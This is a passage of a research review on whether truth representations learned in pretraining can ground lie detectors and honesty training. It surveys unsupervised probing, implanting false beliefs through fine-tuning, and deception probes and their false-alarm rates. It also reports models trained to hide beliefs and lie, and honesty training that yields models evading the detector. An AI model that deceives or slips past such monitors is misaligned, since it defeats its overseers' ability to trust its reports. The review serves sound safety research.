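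Probes fitted with labels worked well throughout, so the right answers were still in the activations. Burns had hoped that a model would have only a few features resembling truth, which researchers could check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict web text. All of these features would satisfy the same logical rules as truth.

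*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposes one fix, which is to group similar contrast pairs and normalize each group separately. This could remove a distraction like "Banana", but the next most salient feature may not be truth either.

### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took a different approach that uses a base model's predictions instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts with a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the labels that fit together best according to the model. It scores a set of labels by

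score = α × mutual predictability − inconsistency

To calculate mutual predictability, ICM takes each claim in turn, shows the model all the other claims with their proposed labels, and finds the log probability the model gives to that claim's proposed label. It then adds up these log probabilities. Inconsistency is the number of pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as the rule that two different answers to a question can't both be true. The constant α sets the balance between mutual predictability and inconsistency, and Wen and colleagues start it at 50.

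Consider four claims, which place Paris in France, Paris in Italy, Rome in Italy and Rome in France. The probabilities below are invented.

| Labels | Probability of each label given the others | Mutual predictability | Inconsistency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for both cities | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| Correct for Paris, reversed for Rome | 0.5 | −2.77 | 0 | −139 |
| All four "true" | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

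The correct labels score far higher than the mixed ones because they follow a pattern the model recognises. But labelling every statement true scores higher still, because a label that never changes is the easiest to predict and the penalty for contradictions is too small to offset that advantage. (The formula counts each of the two contradictions twice.) Wen and colleagues also found that the score alone left many contradictions, so ICM removes them during the search.

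The search starts with about eight randomly labelled claims. In each round it picks a claim, usually an unlabelled one related to claims it has already labelled, and gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labelled claims. If the new label contradicts an old one, ICM compares the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, it still accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T drops from 10 towards 0.01. A fall of 5 points therefore has a 61% chance of acceptance at the start and practically none at the end. Accepting some falls helps the search escape from early mistakes. On average it took between two and four rounds per claim.

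### Results that matched true labels

Wen and colleagues used the finished labels to fine-tune base models from the Llama 3 family, then tested them on new examples.

| Task | Labels from ICM | Comparison labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) | 63.0% |
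| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) | not reported |

ICM's labels were also more useful than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task. If so, even the wrong labels may reflect what the model takes to be true, which a researcher must know to test its honesty.

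The blog-post task tested whether ICM can bring out an ability that people lack. Five annotators identified the male author in 60% of the test pairs, compared with about 80% for ICM, so people could not have taught the model this skill with their own labels. However, blogs often reveal their author's gender, so the model could have learned the pattern from its training text. The task therefore doesn't show that ICM can find truths that the training text gets wrong.

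Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant without human labels. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet judge which of two outputs was more helpful, harmless and honest in 5,000 comparisons. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used its scores to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, gave this assistant about the same overall score as one trained with Anthropic's production human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues) describes an earlier experiment in which an assistant trained this way from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model outperformed its human-supervised counterpart. Both evaluations used reward models to score overall quality, which includes truth but also other things.

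Wen and colleagues tested the limits of ICM with a task designed to make it fail. They imagined a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't associate a poem's quality with mentioning the sun. ICM can find a concept only if the model already associates it with the task description.

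### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain such successes by arguing that pretraining has already supplied the supervision. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set, which is close to the quantity ICM maximises. They prove that, among methods that favour answers a model can describe briefly, the best guarantee of accuracy comes from using the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that generates the correct answers. They take a pretrained model to be the best available approximation of that process.

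That is reasonable for school mathematics, where most written solutions are right. But for popular myths, pretraining approximates what people write, which may be far from the correct answers. In the earlier example of invented health pages, careful writers wrote a fifth of the pages and casual writers wrote the rest. A page has about a 47% chance of repeating five particular myths and about a 12% chance of rejecting all five, so the myths are the more coherent set. ICM's mutual predictability would rate the two sets almost equally, because a fifth rejection after four rejections has a probability of 90%, as does a fifth repetition after four repetitions.

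Adding ordinary questions to the set could break the tie in favour of truth, because careful writers answer those questions correctly more often. With at least 15 of them, even the more demanding measure of coherence favours answering them all correctly and rejecting the myths. Unsupervised elicitation could therefore in principle recover an unpopular truth, if the people who believe it are also more reliable about everything else.

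### Simpler methods do almost as well

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested which parts of ICM matter. They prompted a base model with a few randomly labelled examples. Depending on the task, this closed 53 to 93% of the gap between the model's performance with no examples and its performance with many correctly labelled ones. Since random labels carry no information about the right answers, much of what ICM achieves must come from showing the model what kind of task it faces.

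A method called bootstrapping closed most of what remained. The model first labels some claims without examples, then uses those labels as examples for labelling more claims, and so on. Combined with a rule against contradictions, two rounds of this closed 83 to 100% of the gap. Fine-tuning on these labels closed 91 to 99% of the corresponding gap. These results came from about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000 examples, true labels raised accuracy by about 10 more points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing and some fell almost to chance. Large amounts of labelled data probably teach a model something new rather than bringing out what it already knows.

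The replication also weakens two of ICM's most interesting results. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the base model scored about 75% without any examples, compared with about 78% with correctly labelled ones. That leaves an unsupervised method very little room to improve the score, although the model is still much better at the task than people.

TruthfulQA matters more here, since its questions have popular wrong answers. But ICM's rule against contradictions on TruthfulQA relied on the true labels. It required any two answers with the same true label to receive the same predicted label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the false answers include London, Rome and Moscow. Under the rule, these must all be labeled true or all be labeled false. If the model can tell that one is wrong, or just that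 they can't all be right, it can then label them all correctly. Leakage of the true labels isn't the whole explanation, because bootstrapping without the rule also came close to the performance of true labels. But the wording of TruthfulQA's answers also offers clues, so the 90.9% is poor evidence that a base model can tell truth from popular error.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM itself on the two tasks they tried, even with the official code and settings that its developers confirmed. On the comparisons of chatbot responses, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65%. Stopping the search at its best point would have required the true labels, which an unsupervised method doesn't have. One of Wen's co-authors had replicated the original findings with separate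 code on a different base model, so the method can work, but it seems fragile.

### When something else stands out more

In these tests, truth or quality was usually the most salient difference between the examples. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when it isn't. The paper reports tests of CCS, principal components, bootstrapping and several other methods on versions of Llama 3.1 with no post-training, so the results apply directly to what models learn in pretraining.

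Canavan and colleagues had the model choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and added to the prompt that a professor favoured one of them, picked at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one of the solutions lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The size of the drop therefore seems to depend on how much a distraction stands out. As in the earlier test of sycophantic lies, some of the drop caused by the professor's opinion may reflect reasonable trust in an expert. Normalizing groups of similar pairs separately, which Laurito and colleagues had proposed for such cases, made no appreciable difference.

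The methods failed more clearly on political statements. Canavan and colleagues took claims fact-checked by PolitiFact and prompted the model to say either whether each claim was left-wing or whether it was factually correct. When the prompt asked about politics, the labels from every method matched political leaning better than accuracy. When it asked about accuracy, the labels from almost every method still matched political leaning better, and the only exceptions were methods that combined many principal components. The 8-billion-parameter model may not have known whether many of the claims were accurate, while their wording would often have revealed their political leaning. But a user who asked which claims were true would have received a political classification without warning.

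### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

Unsupervised methods can also fail when the training examples are unbalanced. If the correct answer to every question in the earlier CCS example were "Yes", as it is for "Are cats mammals?", with 6 for "Yes" and −6 for "No", the averages would also be 6 and −6. Normalization would then reduce both numbers to zero, removing the difference due to truth along with the difference due to wording. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and principal components performed much worse when all the maths solutions in the training set were correct. This reasoning doesn't explain why the methods did about as well as with a balanced set, or better, when all the solutions were incorrect.

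Unbalanced sets are common when researchers want to detect something rare. In another test, the model read sequences of ten computer commands and had to rank malicious ones above safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, none of the methods that learned from those examples had an AUROC above 0.75.

A good method should also give intermediate scores to questions that have no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as whether the right to bear arms is a fundamental liberty. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but all of them scored the opinions about as extremely as the maths. In a shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that bootstrapping classified all the politically liberal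 answers as correct. Those labels are easy to predict from one another, so a method that rewards coherence does not penalise them.

### Using easy cases to reach hard ones

The obvious remedy is to train a probe on a few labels where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also works where they aren't, which is called easy-to-hard generalization. Canavan and colleagues fitted a probe to labelled comparisons of numbers, such as which of two is larger, and applied it to the harder tasks. Because it never used the unbalanced training set, it did best at detecting malicious commands, with an AUROC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model. On the political statements, it followed political leaning, as most of the unsupervised methods did. Adding the labelled comparisons to the CCS loss or combining many probes sometimes helped, but neither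 was reliable on any of the problems.

Easy labels rule out a probe that detects only whether a prompt ends in "Banana", but not one that detects common opinion. Base models seem to represent truth in some form, since probes fitted with labels can detect it even when the unsupervised methods find something else. But nothing in the activations marks it as the feature a researcher wants. Many other features satisfy logical consistency equally well, and which feature is most salient depends on what else the text contains.

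The failures would also be hard to notice in the cases that matter most. Canavan and colleagues needed the true labels to see that their methods had sorted claims by politics. Someone who used the same methods on questions that no person can answer would get equally confident and coherent labels, but would have no way to check what those labels tracked.

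## Whether it can anchor lie detection and honesty training

Developers who have reliable labels for some statements could use them to fit a truth probe to the base model, then use the probe to check the finished assistant's claims. This works only if the probe still measures the same thing after later training and remains accurate when the assistant lies.

### The direction stays while the facts move

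Post-training seems to barely change the truth direction for plain facts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found very similar truth directions in base models and their post-trained versions. Probes fitted to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B also worked on the post-trained versions, which is stronger evidence because the angle between two directions can be misleading. But assistants rarely have a reason to lie about plain facts. They do have a reason to lie when flattering a user, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes fitted to other kinds of truth worked less well on flattering answers in chat models than in base models.

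Some of the model components that carry information about truth also survive fine-tuning. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry different information between tokens. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, fitted a separate probe to each head and used the probe's accuracy as the head's "Truth Score". The scores in a language model and in a version extended to handle images had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.98. With different test data for the two models, the correlation in one family fell to between 0.51 and 0.64, but between unrelated models it was only 0.04 to 0.08. The scores within a family probably stayed similar because fine-tuning hardly changed the heads' weights. The low correlation between unrelated models doesn't mean that they handle truth differently, because heads with the same number in separately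 trained networks needn't have the same function.

However, "truthful" here means faithful to the context. Choi and colleagues gave the model a passage or an image with each question and counted an answer as truthful if the passage or image supported it. If a passage said that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a faithful answer would repeat the myth. One of the two main model families also descends from Vicuna, which had already been tuned for chat, so only part of this evidence concerns what models learn from pretraining.

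Even if the direction doesn't change, later training can move individual statements along it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, usually one at a time. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they had a language model generate tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if it were true. They then fine-tuned Llama to predict 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

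The fine-tuned models used the false facts in tasks that didn't mention them, such as writing code for a smart oven. They mostly stuck to these false facts when told that they had been trained on something false, and when another model argued against the facts over several turns. Probes fitted to general knowledge mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

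This method trains a model only to predict text, as pretraining does, so its results are evidence about what models learn from prediction. Enough consistent text made the model represent a falsehood as true, which fits the repetition view. But the method mostly failed for a falsehood about gravity, which suggests that a claim also has to fit with the rest of what the model has learned. That is closer to the truth-tracking view. The comparison to pretraining is imperfect, because few real myths get 40,000 detailed documents in a row and this model had already been through post-training.

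These readings may not be a failure of the probes. If the model now accepts that cakes bake at 450°F, it is mistaken but not lying, and a lie detector should not flag the claim. It is more worrying that the probes gave similar readings when a false fact came only from a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. Models with such prompts often dropped the claim when challenged, so the probes couldn't distinguish a claim the model held firmly from one it had only picked up from its instructions.

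Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. For each of these 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. An auditor could not easily copy this method, because it requires knowing which implanted facts are false. The probes may also have picked up on style, since the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

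Developers could keep a frozen copy of the base model and use it to check the assistant's claims. Later training could not alter the copy, but the check would show only whether a claim matched what the base model represented as true. If the assistant had since learned to correct one of the base model's errors, the check would wrongly flag the correction as a lie.

### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

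If training a model to say false things erased its truth signal, that signal could not anchor lie detection or honesty training. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. Zolfaghari made two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one fine-tuned on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong ones. Before fine-tuning, the best probes separated the honest and dishonest conditions with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84. Afterwards, the AUROC was 1.0, or very nearly, for all five models.

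But after fine-tuning, the honest and dishonest activations come from two different networks, so a probe can succeed by detecting which network produced them. Zolfaghari checked this by fine-tuning two more copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes could tell these copies apart with an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the first layer. The direction that separated the copies was almost perpendicular to the honesty direction, which suggests that the two signals are partly distinct. However, angles are weak evidence of that, and removing the direction that separated the copies also made the honesty probe less confident.

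Two other results suggest that the probes detect a fingerprint of the training run. In four of the models, the separation was perfect by the third layer or earlier, which gives the network few layers in which to look up an answer and compare it with the one given. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. The probes did transfer to questions from a different exam, but they could also do that by detecting the fingerprint.

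The experiment therefore shows that training on falsehoods leaves a strong trace in the model. It does not show whether the dishonest versions still contain the correct answers, and Zolfaghari does not claim that they do.

### What deception probes catch

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the best-known probes for lies in 2025. They showed a model statements of fact after instructing it to be either honest or dishonest, and fitted a linear probe to tell the two cases apart. They then tested the probe on strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to achieve a goal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the resulting AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999.

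A detector in use also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it.

Suppose an assistant gives a million answers and one in a thousand is a lie. A detector with those corrected figures would catch 732 of the 1,000 lies, but it would also flag 9,990 honest answers. Only about one in fifteen flagged answers would be a lie. That could be good enough for choosing which answers to investigate, but a flag alone would not justify much confidence that an answer is a lie.

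A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many deceptive records when the false alarm rate is kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents using software tools under pressure. Its probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the deceptive records at a 2% false alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. Google's Gemini had produced these records, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them. The probe could therefore pick up only what GLM-4.7-Flash worked out from the text, not what Gemini took to be true.

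Lies a model has learned in training are harder to catch than lies it is instructed to tell. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on models they had trained to hide a belief that still appears in the models' written reasoning. One group of models believes the user is female. These models use feminine endings when translating a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery into French, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed as honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

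| Detector | Lies told on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another language model that read the written reasoning scored highest on the trained liars, at 0.82. The comparison favours this model because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that were evident in the reasoning. The first probe's AUROC fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of its failure came from a badly placed threshold.

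Training wasn't the only cause of these failures either. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make the model keep the same secret about the user's gender, the first and third detectors still did little better than chance. But the "did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably explains why that probe did worse on the trained version.

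The results on prompted lies are more encouraging. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues trained their lying models from only two closely related models, so it is unknown whether the same trend would hold for models trained to lie.

### Falsehoods told in character

Role-play can also test what a lie detector detects. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models answer yes-or-no questions as 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They kept only questions that each model answered correctly out of character. Many people would call the characters' false answers acting, but the paper counts them as lies because a falsehood can mislead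 a user whatever the reason for it.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, and most seemed to work at first. But every false answer came with a character's prompt and every true one with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", so a probe could do well just by detecting the prompt. When they placed both answers after the character's prompt, several probes fell below chance.

They suspected that the probes were tracking properties that usually accompany truth, so they built a test for each property in which it accompanies falsehood instead. In one test, false answers are more likely than true ones. In another, the character privately believes the false answer. In the third, the false answer is the obedient one. A prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank the correct "(13)" above the wrong "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

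| What the probe was fitted to | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Falsehood more likely | Character believes falsehood | Falsehood obeys instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same kind of statements, written as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
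| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Chat replies, including orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last column, nearly every earlier probe treated the obedient answer as the true one. The only exception was hardly a success, because it had ranked lies above truths in the ordinary comparison.

The last row shows a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on elementary facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. They included questions where the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, and labelled each answer only by whether it was correct. The probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, since they designed its training data to rule out those mistakes. Its success with the 15 characters is more informative, because the training data included no characters.

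This result is the best support so far for using truth as an anchor. The probe's labels cover only facts that anyone can look up, and nobody had to decide whether a model was lying. The result also suggests that a model playing a flat-earther still represents the Earth's shape in a way that doesn't depend on the character, as the weaker version of the speaker view predicts.

But the questions all concern facts that the models normally get right, so the test can't separate truth from common opinion. The characters also answered only one question at a time, so the results may not hold in long conversations. Lampinen and colleagues fitted their probe with "opposite day" prompts, which serve much the same purpose as orders to answer wrongly, and long conversations still reversed its readings. There are probably other confusions that nobody has tested for. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you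 lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### Right answers and prescribed answers

Jayabahu argues that the way researchers fit a probe can make it do worse than chance on a lying model, so a below-chance score doesn't by itself show that the model has hidden or lost the truth. In his main experiment, the prompt gives the value of an "access flag", either 0 or 1, and the model earns rewards for reporting it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival.

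Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B until it lied to a rival every time. A truth probe fitted only to conversations with an ally had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

The low score can't mean that the information is gone, because a probe without information would score about 0.5. A score of 0.006 is an almost perfect ranking in reverse. With the ally, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so the labels can't show which of them the probe has learned. With the rival, they are always opposite:

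| Listener | Flag | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

With the rival, the probe's AUROCs for the true value and the prescribed answer must therefore add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.006 at detecting the truth scores 0.994 at detecting the prescribed answer. Something similar happened when researchers fitted probes to statements without "not" and then tested them on negations.

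However, the labels don't determine what a particular probe will do. Two other models learned to give the rival the same answer regardless of the flag, and probes fitted only to the ally scored 0.815 and 0.969 on those models.

The second probe's perfect score also has limits. The probe was trained on labelled lies and on about twice as many examples as the first. It may have detected a copy of the flag's value carried forward from the prompt, which is much easier than detecting a judgement of truth. In another version, the model had to work out the flag's value by comparing two quantities. A probe fitted to both listeners again scored 1.000 on Gemma, but only in later layers, and Gemma lied to the rival only about half the time.

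Jayabahu also found that a fixed probe gave more consistent results across instruction wordings than probes refitted for each one. He tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 differently worded instructions about deceiving rivals. When he fitted a new probe for each wording, always on conversations with the ally, the AUROC with the rival ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe fitted under another wording and not refitted stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. But fixed probes did not always carry over to a new task. One fitted to stated flags fell to 0.282 when the model had to work out the value.

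A probe fitted to a base model would avoid part of this problem, because nobody prescribes an answer when a base model reads "Paris is in France". But two labels still coincide, since the statement is both true and what nearly everyone writes. Separating them would require popular myths, which are false but widely repeated, just as Jayabahu needed labelled lies to separate his two labels.

### Lies and honest denials in the same words

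Some lies contain no false claim about the world. If a model knows the answer to a question but says "I do not know the answer", the sentence is a lie only because the model does know it.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied such lies using questions on hazardous subjects. In Llama's answers, 125 of 139 lies were denials of knowledge. A detector that only checked whether the reply denied knowledge would therefore have an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. To rule out detection from wording alone, they compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence.

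They first tried directions based on the difference between a model's activations when it role-plays deceptive characters and when it role-plays honest ones. Across a wider set of lies, one of these directions did better than ordinary probes on three of four models. But on the identically worded denials, the main role-play directions did no better than random directions could on Llama and Qwen, so their success with denials had mostly come from differences in wording.

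The other method starts from what a model knows. Al Zami and colleagues took 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They placed the same scripted denial after every question and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction. Along this direction, lies scored higher than identically worded honest denials on two of the four models. The separation was narrow on a third, and the method failed on the fourth.

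The method needs no examples of a model choosing to lie, so it is a good template for anchoring lie detection and honesty training. However, the known and unknowable questions differ in topic and form. A classifier given only their text could tell them apart 95% of the time, so part of the signal may come from the kind of question. A second direction, derived from more closely matched questions, still passed the tests that Al Zami and colleagues had fixed in advance.

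None of this has yet produced a practical lie detector. With thresholds set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors tested this way caught even half of the lies on any model.

### Steering a model towards truth

If a model represents the truth but writes something else, changing its activations might make it write what it represents. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early attempt at this. It reports that in LLaMA 7B, a base model, a probe judged answers to TruthfulQA questions about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions.

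"Inference-Time Intervention" fitted a probe to each attention head and kept the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. As the model generated each token, the method shifted these heads' activations along a direction associated with truth, by a fixed multiple of their standard deviation along that direction. On the instruction-tuned Alpaca, this raised a score that combines truthfulness and informativeness from 32.5% to 65.1%. Larger shifts made the model answer "I have no comment" more often, which is truthful but uninformative.

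The gain was smaller on the base model. With labels for 5% of the questions, steering raised the combined score from 30.5% to 43.5%, but putting worked examples in the prompt raised it to 49.5%. On three other tests of knowledge, steering improved accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. TruthfulQA's wording can also reveal which answers are true, so some of the large gain may reflect the style of its answers.

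Labels also affected how well steering worked. The base model scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% when steered along a random direction, 33.4% along one found by CCS, and 42.3% along one found from labelled answers. Even CCS relied on labels to determine which end of its direction meant "true". The activations may contain a general notion of truth, but in this case finding the part that changed the model's answers required labels.

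A direction that reads truth well may also do little to change what a model writes. In Jayabahu's game, the probe read the flag perfectly, but steering the trained Gemma model along the probe's direction produced at most two truthful answers in a thousand at the strengths he tested.

Choi and colleagues had more success by strengthening the heads with high Truth Scores instead of adding a direction. Scores measured in a text model worked about as well in the image-reading models descended from it as scores measured directly in those models. This is very close to how an anchor should work, because one measurement in the text model can be reused across its descendants. Strengthening these heads made the descendants more faithful to the image or passage they were given, which isn't the same as making them honest.

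### Training with a lie detector

Steering has to be applied every time a model runs, so developers would prefer to train the model to be honest. A lie detector could help by flagging answers for closer review. But training could then reward the model for passing the detector, which it can do without being honest.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when post-training with a lie detector leads to honesty rather than evasion. They fitted a probe on a small number of trustworthy labels, then used its outputs to help label a much larger set of answers for post-training. Some of the resulting models were honest, while others mostly deceived without the probe detecting it.

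For training to favour honesty, the detector had to catch most lies, and Cundy and Gleave recommend a rate above 90%. Training the model on a fixed set of example answers, instead of having it generate its own, also helped. When the model did generate its own answers, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model helped keep it honest. Cundy and Gleave also recommend a separate monitor that plays no part in the training.

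These conditions are hard to meet with present detectors. On models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, the best probe had a balanced accuracy of only 0.65. A base model can't serve as the honest reference either, because it produces whatever text its context makes likely, true or false. Cundy and Gleave started from models already trained to be honest, and counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted information in the prompt. They could therefore always tell which answers were lies, which developers often can't do.

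Their detector read the original model's activations as that model processed the new model's answers, a setup much like the frozen copy of a base model described earlier. Training could not change the original model, but it could change the answers. So even with a fixed anchor, training can still reward deception where the detector is wrong.

Developers can also train an assistant on a pretrained model's own judgements instead of human labels, as Wen and colleagues did. But this rewards whatever the pretrained model rates as good or true, including any popular mistakes it has learned.

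### Which labels people still have to trust

Developers have to know what a model takes to be true in order to reward honesty. They also need cases in which they already know that a model is lying, so that they can test a lie detector.

Researchers can look for a notion of truth from pretraining using statements such as "Paris is in France", without first deciding whether any model is honest. Human raters never rewarded the base model for pleasing them, so a probe fitted to it could reveal an assistant that has merely learned to say what raters like. Good evidence suggests that the truth direction remains after post-training for simple facts. But none of these studies tested an unchanged base-model probe on an assistant trained to lie, which is what the proposal requires.

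Before developers can use a probe that separates true statements from false ones as a lie detector, they need to show that it still works when a model lies. This requires examples of lies that they have verified by other means. They also need answers they know to be honest to set a detection threshold, and new trusted labels during honesty training to check that the detector still works.

Some of these labels are easy to get. Anyone can check the symbol for iron, and von Klinski and colleagues' probe needed little more than such facts and instructions telling the model to answer wrongly. Labels that would separate truth from common opinion are harder to get, because they have to come from questions that most writers get wrong but researchers can settle independently, as they have for knuckle cracking.

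For the hardest questions, nobody can supply reliable labels. Suppose a program contains a bug too subtle for any engineer to see, and a truth probe marks "this code is correct" as true. The assistant may have missed the bug, or the probe may be tracking what an engineer would think. An engineer's label can't distinguish these explanations, because it would be "correct" in either case.
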